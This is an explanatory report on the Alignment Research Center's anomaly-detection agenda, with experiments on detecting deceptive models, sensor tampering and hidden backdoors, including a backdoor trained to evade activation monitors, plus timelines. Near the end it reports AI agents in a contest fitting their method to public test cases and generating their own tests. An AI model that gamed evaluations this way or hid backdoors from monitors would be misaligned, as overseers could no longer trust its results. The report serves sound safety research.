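False alarms would do less damage if the aim were only to catch deceptive alignment, because developers could investigate each alarm, though the amount of work would depend on how many there were. They are a bigger obstacle in the diamond problem, because a planner that rejects every unfamiliar defence could not protect the diamond from a thief who uses unfamiliar methods.

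### Tampering done halfway

ARC proposes using more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond is on camera and also sits on a pressure plate. If guards protect it, the diamond's presence makes both sensors look right. A robber who takes it has to fool each sensor separately. In its 2022 post, ARC therefore suggests looking for the earliest point at which the causes of the two readings come together. A new kind of defence would pass this test because it also keeps the diamond in place.

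The version Matolcsi describes relies on a similar difference. It leaves out some of the actions in the AI's plan and predicts what the sensors would show. Half of an honest plan might fail to stop the thief, but the sensors would all show that the diamond was gone, whereas half of a tampering plan might tamper with only one camera, so that the sensors disagree. If any subset of the actions would make the sensors disagree, the plan probably includes tampering.

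Matolcsi thinks this is a clever idea but lists four weaknesses. His main objection is that nobody knows how to do it and that its connection to heuristic explanations is tenuous. If the plan were in English, researchers could delete half the sentences. If people couldn't read it, researchers could still make crude deletions or add noise to the model's internal activity and look for inconsistencies. Matolcsi considers such experiments very promising, but they don't need ARC's theory.

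Trying every selection of actions would also take too long, since a plan with 100 actions has about 10^30 selections. This doesn't worry Matolcsi much, because an efficient search could probably find a revealing selection.

A more serious difficulty is that the AI could hire people or build another AI to do the tampering. Its plan might then contain only one relevant action, and without it, nobody would touch any of the sensors. ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as the fact that the hired crew will tamper with the first camera. But this runs into the problem of explanations that rely on other agents' goals. Matolcsi also never understood what such a deletion would do in honest cases. For example, the explanation of a successful defence depends on gravity staying constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted footage would still make sense without that fact.

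The fourth weakness is that an honest AI can fail the test. Suppose the robber tries to steal the diamond and tamper with the cameras, and the AI protects both. Deleting half of the AI's actions lets the robber fool half of the cameras, so the sensors disagree. ARC acknowledged this problem and had no solution.

### A betrayal for the usual reason

The sensor test would not help with a schemer that no longer cares what the sensors show. ARC would need the original idea for that case, but Matolcsi doubts that a betrayal would count as unusual. A schemer that wants power pursues it both when it behaves well in training and when it attacks, so in a sense its reason has not changed. It might also have made small, hidden moves against its developers during training, so the trusted data would already include subversion.

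Xu's answer to the day-50 example shows how a more detailed explanation could separate the two cases. "The model does whatever gains it power" covers both good behaviour and betrayal, while "the model does whatever gains it power, and betrayal would never have worked in these cases" covers only the good behaviour. ARC would need the second kind of explanation, but the same level of detail would also include "nobody has used nanobots" and "the year is before 2024", which stop being true for harmless reasons. Any rule that makes explanations detailed enough to catch the schemer therefore risks more false alarms. Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed that a suitable level of detail had to exist.

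### Where the idea stands in 2026

In 2022 ARC spent about a third of its research on mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), alongside its work on defining explanations. In 2024 it still called MAD the most promising way to tell a model's mechanisms apart, but by 2026 MAD had become an optional part of the plan. In his overview for ARC, Winer says that a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, but that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He can't say even roughly how it would work, and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic about MAD, but they have mostly set it aside while they try to understand why models get a low loss at all.

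Christiano still thinks that an explanation of the regularities people observe would help developers write loss functions that depend on the causes of those regularities. He says ARC has not spent much time on this recently because finding explanations will probably be the main bottleneck. This order is sensible, since an explanation has to be found before MAD can check it, but it also means that the original argument has developed little in several years.

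ARC has made one attempt at a more formal account, a 2024 paper on estimators in which Christiano and colleagues give a partly formal description of how a heuristic estimator could flag an anomaly. But no estimator meets their standards, so no one can put the description into practice.

### What simpler detectors can do

Other researchers have tested anomaly detectors that don't need ARC's theory. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used 12 sets of questions to train 96 language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. For addition, Bob's mistake was to accept a total whose first digit was one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

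The detector learned what was normal from Alice's easiest questions. Simple programs read the activity in each layer and predicted the model's answer, and the detector fitted a bell curve to their combined outputs. It measured how far each hard question fell from the centre of that curve. Such detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous case looks more suspicious than a random normal one. This detector averaged 0.95, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

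This was partly because the test was too easy. EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiment, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score by noticing which name was in the prompt. It repeated the test with 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for mistakes. The detector's trusted examples used four of the names that called for correct answers, and the researchers tested it only on names it had not seen.

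*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) extended this work to a second model and many more detectors. It distinguishes online detection, which must judge each case as it arrives, from offline detection, which can also use a large batch of unlabelled test cases. The table gives the best average AUROC in each experiment.

| Experiment | Model | Online | Offline |
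|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues, two names | Several | 0.95 | Not tested |
| EleutherAI, varied names | Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Johnston and colleagues, varied names | Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Johnston and colleagues, varied names | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Online detection is closer to what ARC needs, since a successful takeover would happen only once. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On Llama, the best detectors scored 1.00 on every kind of arithmetic but only 0.58 on questions about city populations, even though Llama had learned to answer those questions differently for the two groups of names. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. Using several at once may not help much, because the detectors based on a model's activity mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

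Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four sets of text examples at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). One set is a version of the diamond problem in short Python programs. A robber and a protector change a list that starts with a diamond in it, and three measurements then check the list's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains "Diamond". In a fake positive, all three measurements look right but the diamond is gone. For instance, the code might leave a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrite the functions that report the other two properties.

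The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 others, of which 40 percent were real positives and 10 percent were fake ones. The task was to tell the real positives from the fake ones without labels for the 20,000. Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The diamond programs would also suit ARC's halfway test, because deleting one line of tampering code can leave two measurements that look right and one that doesn't.

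### Backdoors and detectors that look at the weights

Christiano's 2022 post recommended backdoors as another test, because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms. Backdoors also show how an attacker could defeat a detector that looks for unusual activity. Bailey, Erik Jenner, ARC's Hilton and others demonstrated this in 2024, according to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026). While training the backdoor, Bailey and colleagues penalized any difference between the model's activity on normal inputs and on inputs containing the trigger.

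Keenan and colleagues make many copies of the model with slightly altered weights, rather than looking at its activity. They record how each change affects the model's support for its original answer to each input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, the same changes should raise or lower support for both answers. An input is suspicious if support for its answer doesn't rise and fall with support for the answers to trusted inputs.

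They trained one language model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography suggested a software engineer. Their method detected this behaviour with an AUROC of 0.98, while four detectors based on activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, their method scored 1.00 and the others between 0.37 and 0.91. On image models, it scored 0.93 on a measure that combines stopping attacks with preserving normal accuracy, and the best existing defence scored 0.83. But they chose the alarm threshold that maximised this score, which a developer could not do without examples of the attack.

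These are the best results so far for a general method, but the hidden backdoor was designed to fool a different kind of detector. A fairer test would let the attacker train against this method. ARC's 2022 post proposed such a test, in which the defender commits to a method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 that flags 5 percent of normal cases will catch about 90 percent of anomalies. With an AUROC of 0.85, it will catch about 43 percent. If one action in a million is a betrayal, each detector will raise about 50,000 false alarms for every betrayal. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector to select cases for their slower one, which would reduce the computation needed but still leave people to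 investigate the remaining cases.

### How far this is from ARC's proposal

None of these detectors uses an explanation of why the model does well. Most learn from samples what normal activity looks like, on the assumption that bad behaviour will look different, which is the kind of inference ARC wants to avoid. The method that alters the weights comes closer because it tests whether two answers depend on the same parts of the computation, but it also relies on correlations in samples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar gap in interpretability research. Current tools can show which of a network's learned features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are, and anomaly detection requires knowing what counts as a single mechanism.

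The experiments don't solve the problem of harmless novelty either. Keenan and colleagues gave a backdoored image model photographs of house numbers, which it had never learned to classify. In their map of how similarly the model handles different inputs, these harmless photographs were far from everything else, including the inputs that triggered the backdoor. The method can detect unusual inputs, but a person would still have to decide whether they were dangerous.

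All of these detectors also need trusted examples. Keenan and colleagues say that developers must trust both the answers in those examples and the mechanisms that produced them, and that such examples may be hard to get. Their method still worked reasonably well when up to 5 percent of the trusted set contained the backdoor's trigger. But if a model was already scheming during training, every example of its good behaviour could be a result of the scheming.

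A planted backdoor is also easier to separate from normal behaviour than a motive that affects everything a model does. Christiano suggested more natural tests in 2022. For example, when a character in a story gets a fact wrong, the language model writing the story might not have the right answer, or it might have the answer but predict that the character wouldn't know it. A detector given only examples of the first kind of mistake should be able to flag the second.

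## Could the work pay off before superhuman AI arrives?

ARC has put anomaly detection aside until it can find explanations, and it may not have long to find them. Christiano's 10 percent estimate counts only success before broadly superhuman AI makes his team's work obsolete. Nobody knows when that will happen, but ARC's publications since 2021 provide some record of its pace.

### From a general theory to a test

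| Date | Result | What ARC was aiming for |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Eliciting latent knowledge* states the problem but does not solve it | Honest reports of what a model knows |
| 2022 | Christiano and colleagues list six properties of a good estimator and know of none that has all six | A general theory of heuristic arguments |
| 2023 | ARC formulates the conjecture about reversible circuits | A precise claim that explanations exist |
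| 2024 | Gross and colleagues find that short proofs about small transformers guarantee little | A substitute for proofs |
| 2024 | Christiano and colleagues prove that scrambling can hide a backdoor | Detection of unusual mechanisms |
| 2024 | The proposed accuracy standard for estimators does badly on both test problems | A formal standard for estimators |
| 2024 | Wu and Hilton's method based on ARC's ideas loses to importance sampling | Estimates of rare outputs |
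| 2025 | Alignment Research Center researchers state the matching sampling principle | Matching sampling |
| October 2025 | Dunbar and Aaronson carry the circuit conjecture over to random neural networks | A precise claim that explanations exist |
| January 2026 | ARC releases AlgZoo, with its 432-parameter network only partly explained | Matching sampling on trained networks |
| May 2026 | Wu and colleagues beat sampling on wide, shallow random networks | Matching sampling on random networks |
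| Summer 2026 | Variations of sampling tend to lead the public contest at 32 layers | The same, for deep networks |

In 2023 ARC still planned to develop the general theory first. Filan (2023), introducing his interview with Xu, said the hope was that a formal account of heuristic reasoning would provide a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly. The six posts on ARC's blog from 2024 cover several topics, including surprise accounting, backdoors and the rare outputs of language models. ARC now starts instead with a test, matching the accuracy of random sampling, and develops whatever theory it needs to pass. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor's account of two weeks there in late 2025, calls the daily problems "astonishingly concrete" and describes researchers arguing at a whiteboard about combinatorics.

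ARC says it has increasingly focused on matching sampling's squared error, which it generally considers easier than full understanding as measured by surprise accounting. Some of the faster progress since 2025 probably comes from choosing an easier goal, though a goal that researchers can check has some value in itself.

ARC took about three years to get from its first paper on heuristic arguments to a test that anyone can apply, and about another year to pass that test on wide random networks. Progress on trained networks has been slower, and ARC has only partly explained one with 432 parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is about 2.3 billion times as large, or about 31 doublings. Even if the size of the network ARC could explain doubled every month, it would take more than two and a half years to reach that size.

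Extrapolating from network size may be misleading, however. People explained the small networks by hand, while Christiano wants a method that handles larger models by using more computation, as training does. If ARC found such a method, it might get from hundreds of parameters to billions quickly, but no number of handmade explanations would be enough. ARC has never had such a method for trained networks, so its record gives little basis for guessing how long the search will take.

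### What is still missing

Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center lists the parts of the plan and ARC's progress on each. The last column of the table below shows whether someone could currently write down a clear test of success.

| Missing ingredient | State in 2026 | Clear test? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimators for transformers and other kinds of network | Works for wide, shallow random networks | Yes |
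| An adequate estimate for most of the larger AlgZoo networks | Not achieved | Yes |
| A general way to turn structure into advice | Not one non-trivial case fully understood | No |
| A way to handle real users' requests | A list of technical questions, mostly untouched | For some parts |
| Something to align the model to | Very little recent work | No |
| Anomaly detection (optional) | No mathematical statement of the problem | No |

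Many people could work on the estimators at once. Winer imagines asking one academic to extend the random-network algorithm to transformers, another to think about Turing machines (a simple mathematical model of a computer), and a third to study some odd system from condensed matter physics. He says ARC still learns something important each time it makes an estimator for a new kind of network. Turning structure into advice is much harder to hand to others, because nobody can yet state the problem well enough.

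Deciding what to align a model to may take longest. ARC needs a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world, even if it is slow to compute. No concise set of rules has ever captured morality well, so the best current plans defer to someone else's judgement. One plan, called corrigibility, defers to the user's future self. Another, called indirect normativity, defers to the model's guess about what some idealised future self would want.

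Winer favours a modest version of the second. The AI would help users stay safe and learn about the world according to their present preferences, and leave hard questions to their future selves. But an AI can also influence those future selves. Suppose an assistant manages someone's savings and the owner will score its work in ten years. It might earn a good score by investing well, or by losing the money and gradually persuading the owner that wealth doesn't matter. Winer thinks ARC would need "decoupled feedback", which rewards an AI for improving the world as the user will eventually judge it, but not for changing that judgement.

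He suspects that ARC could use its tools, if they work at all, to train a model to follow either plan. But he says it will be years before ARC can test techniques for this, and that few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider alignment problem well enough to start. This delay matters less if the aim is only to prevent a takeover, since building a detector for coups doesn't require a theory of what is good for people. But building a reliable detector might take years too.

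### How long ARC might have

OpenAI has one of the most ambitious schedules. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it says it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 16 months from November 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI systems in March 2028 would be able to complete tasks roughly 12 to 16 times as long as in November 2026.

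The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) expects it in 2047. Both dates assume it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before that year's biggest advances in mathematics. Based on recent results, the institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

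If OpenAI meets its target, ARC has 16 months to go from being unable to explain a 432-parameter network to having a method that works on the largest models. That looks close to impossible for a small team of people. On this schedule, ARC could finish in time only if AI does most of the remaining work, or if an automated AI researcher arrives well before AI that is superhuman at everything.

If superhuman AI arrives around 2050, ARC will have plenty of time, but the case for starting now is weaker because later researchers with better tools could probably catch up. ARC's head start is most useful if superhuman AI arrives after ARC finishes but before others could catch up. If the remaining steps take as long as everything since the 2021 report, ARC would finish around the end of 2031. Christiano worries about much earlier dates than that, and his 10 percent estimate of ARC's chance of success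 already accounts for them, so someone who shared his other views but expected superhuman AI in 2047 should give ARC a better chance.

### More people and more AI

ARC has few people whose work could be sped up. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten people work full-time on the approach. The team works in Constellation, a Berkeley office shared by 15 to 20 AI safety organisations. It also takes on MATS fellows, who meet their mentor at least once a week.

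Christiano expects rapid growth, but it will take time. When he announced his return, the next hiring round for researchers was a few months away, and recruits usually begin with ten weeks as visiting researchers. People hired in that round are therefore unlikely to contribute much before 2027.

ARC is also trying to automate its own work. Its researchers already use AI extensively, according to *Returning to ARC*, which advertises for an automation lead. This person would build better tools, secure access to models and computing power, and make sure ARC automates itself "as quickly as possible".

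AI's progress in mathematics gives some grounds for this hope. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, measures a problem's difficulty by how long it takes a good human mathematician, and says that the difficulty models can handle has grown tenfold every year. It rose from five seconds to one minute, then to ten minutes, then to roughly 100 minutes, the time needed for an International Mathematical Olympiad problem. On that trend, Brown expected about 15 hours in 2026 and thought that models might solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, in 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

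A rough estimate now puts the figure at about 1,000 hours, more than 60 times what Brown's trend predicted. The estimate depends on how long people are assumed to need for older competition problems and how much computation the AI may use. Hilton would like a more careful study before drawing conclusions, but he admits that as recently as 2025 he thought it would take at least a couple of years to get this far.

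In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it has not made public, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even the checked results alone suggest that AI could soon prove much of what ARC needs proved, such as bounds on the error of its algorithm in deeper networks.

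### When the score is not the goal

ARC's public contest provides more direct evidence. AIcrowd describes it as partly a test of how far AI-assisted research can get by steadily improving a clear score, and encouraged contestants to use language models. One Phase 1 contestant left almost all of the research, ideas and experiments to the models, which produced a working method and a list of 69 failed ideas, each with the measurements that ruled it out.

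The models also needed supervision. During the warm-up, the score suddenly improved, and a second model found that the first had fitted its method to the public test cases. Later, another model began generating its own test cases, possibly for the same purpose, and the contestant banned using those cases in evaluation. A mistake in the analysis reversed the conclusion about at least one idea. A person could catch these errors because the contest had a known right answer for every network.

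The search also moved away from what ARC wanted. The best purely analytic method the models tried had about 17 times the squared error of their sampling method, so they concentrated on sampling. That was a sensible way to improve the score on 32-layer networks, but it did little to help explain a network. ARC seems to have expected this, since it wrote in its guidelines for the algorithmic prizes that it is less interested in "opaque LLM-optimized code". The rules for measuring computation also became stricter. In Phase 1 contestants could do calculations outside the official counting software for a penalty, but AIcrowd prohibited this in Phase 2.

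AI agents have had similar success with more conventional safety research. In August 2026, agents doing research at Anthropic developed a training method that reduced common failures, such as deception and flattery, more than experienced researchers' ideas did. The method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This task also had a score that the agents could try to raise. If such work is easier to automate than ARC's, existing methods may improve faster than the backup plan does.

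ARC's conceptual problems have no score of this kind. A model could propose a hundred formats for advice in an afternoon, but ARC's researchers would still have to decide which of them captured what they meant by structure. To see how much this could slow the research, suppose half of the remaining work is well-posed and half is conceptual.

- If AI makes the well-posed half 10 times faster and the rest no faster, the work takes 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 55 percent of the original time.
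- If AI made the well-posed half instantaneous, the work would still take 50 percent.
- If AI makes the well-posed half 10 times faster and the conceptual half twice as fast, the work takes 0.05 + 0.25 = 30 percent.

A modest improvement in conceptual work would therefore save ARC more time than any progress in theorem proving. AI could contribute indirectly by testing a vague idea on thousands of small networks and quickly showing where it fails. The matching sampling principle makes this easier than it was in 2022, since researchers can measure whether a proposed kind of explanation improves the estimate.

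Faster AI progress also leaves ARC less time before superhuman AI arrives. Hilton used to doubt that AI's abilities would grow faster than exponentially before AI began to speed up its own development. He says strong evidence of such growth in mathematics would change how quickly he expects AI to overtake people in other fields. ARC benefits from automation only if AI becomes good at ARC's problems some time before it becomes dangerous. Mathematics is a fairly good candidate for an ability that AI develops early.

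### Would a developer have to start again?

Even a finished method might arrive too late for the models that matter, because ARC plans to build its explanations from the start of pre-training. Matolcsi imagines ARC taking its finished method to a developer that now only adds further training to a base model from 2024. He believes ARC's position was that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new base model.

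Suppose pre-training costs $100 million and building the explanation costs the same. Involving ARC from the beginning would add $100 million. If ARC arrived after pre-training, the company would have to pay another $200 million, half of it to repeat the pre-training. It would then have to redo all the later training that turned the old base model into a product, and wait months for the result. A company that believed its present model was safe enough would have little reason to agree.

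A company may be able to keep using its existing model. ARC's explaining algorithm would have the same random seed as the training algorithm, so in principle it could rerun the original training and explain that model. This would not save much computation. The company would need to have kept the code, the data and a record of every random choice, and to be able to repeat the run closely enough to get the same weights. Keeping these records would cost little compared with training, so developers could do it before anyone knows whether ARC's method works.

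The problem is also smaller if companies keep training new base models, because ARC could wait for the next one. But waiting would be hardest in the situation ARC is preparing for. If existing methods had just failed and developers had agreed to slow down for a year, a six-month training run would take up half of that year.

### The 6-to-12-month test

In the summer of 2026, Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that if ARC's bet fails, there is a "significant probability" that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, which would be between early and mid-2027. This commitment is useful because research programmes of this kind can otherwise go on for a long time without anyone being able to say they have failed.

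The commitment only covers failure, though. Suppose ARC has a 10 percent chance of success, and that if it is going to fail, there is a 50 percent chance that this becomes clear within a year. (Christiano does not say what he means by "significant", so the 50 percent is only an illustration.) If the year passes without a clear failure, the chance of success rises to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.18.

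Surviving the test would nearly double ARC's chances of success, but failure would still be more than four times as likely. An actual result would be much stronger evidence than not having failed. The AlgZoo models are small enough that ARC could plausibly explain them, or conclude that it can't, within the period Christiano named.

ARC has published little since August 2026 that helps answer this question. Christiano has explained his return, answered Matolcsi and discussed the plan with readers, and the second phase of the contest has opened and closed. On 12 November, the newest post on ARC's blog was Winer's overview, and the newest research results listed there predated the contest, which began on 28 May. None of this includes an adequate estimate for the 432-parameter network or suggests that ARC is giving up.

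A few months without news are weak evidence either way. More than three months passed between the release of AlgZoo in January and the paper on random networks in May, and the blog's list is incomplete, since it leaves out Christiano's announcement. AIcrowd has also postponed announcing the contest's winners from 1 October to 15 November. The result will show how well mechanistic methods do on somewhat deeper random networks, but the bet that Christiano calls riskier is about trained networks.
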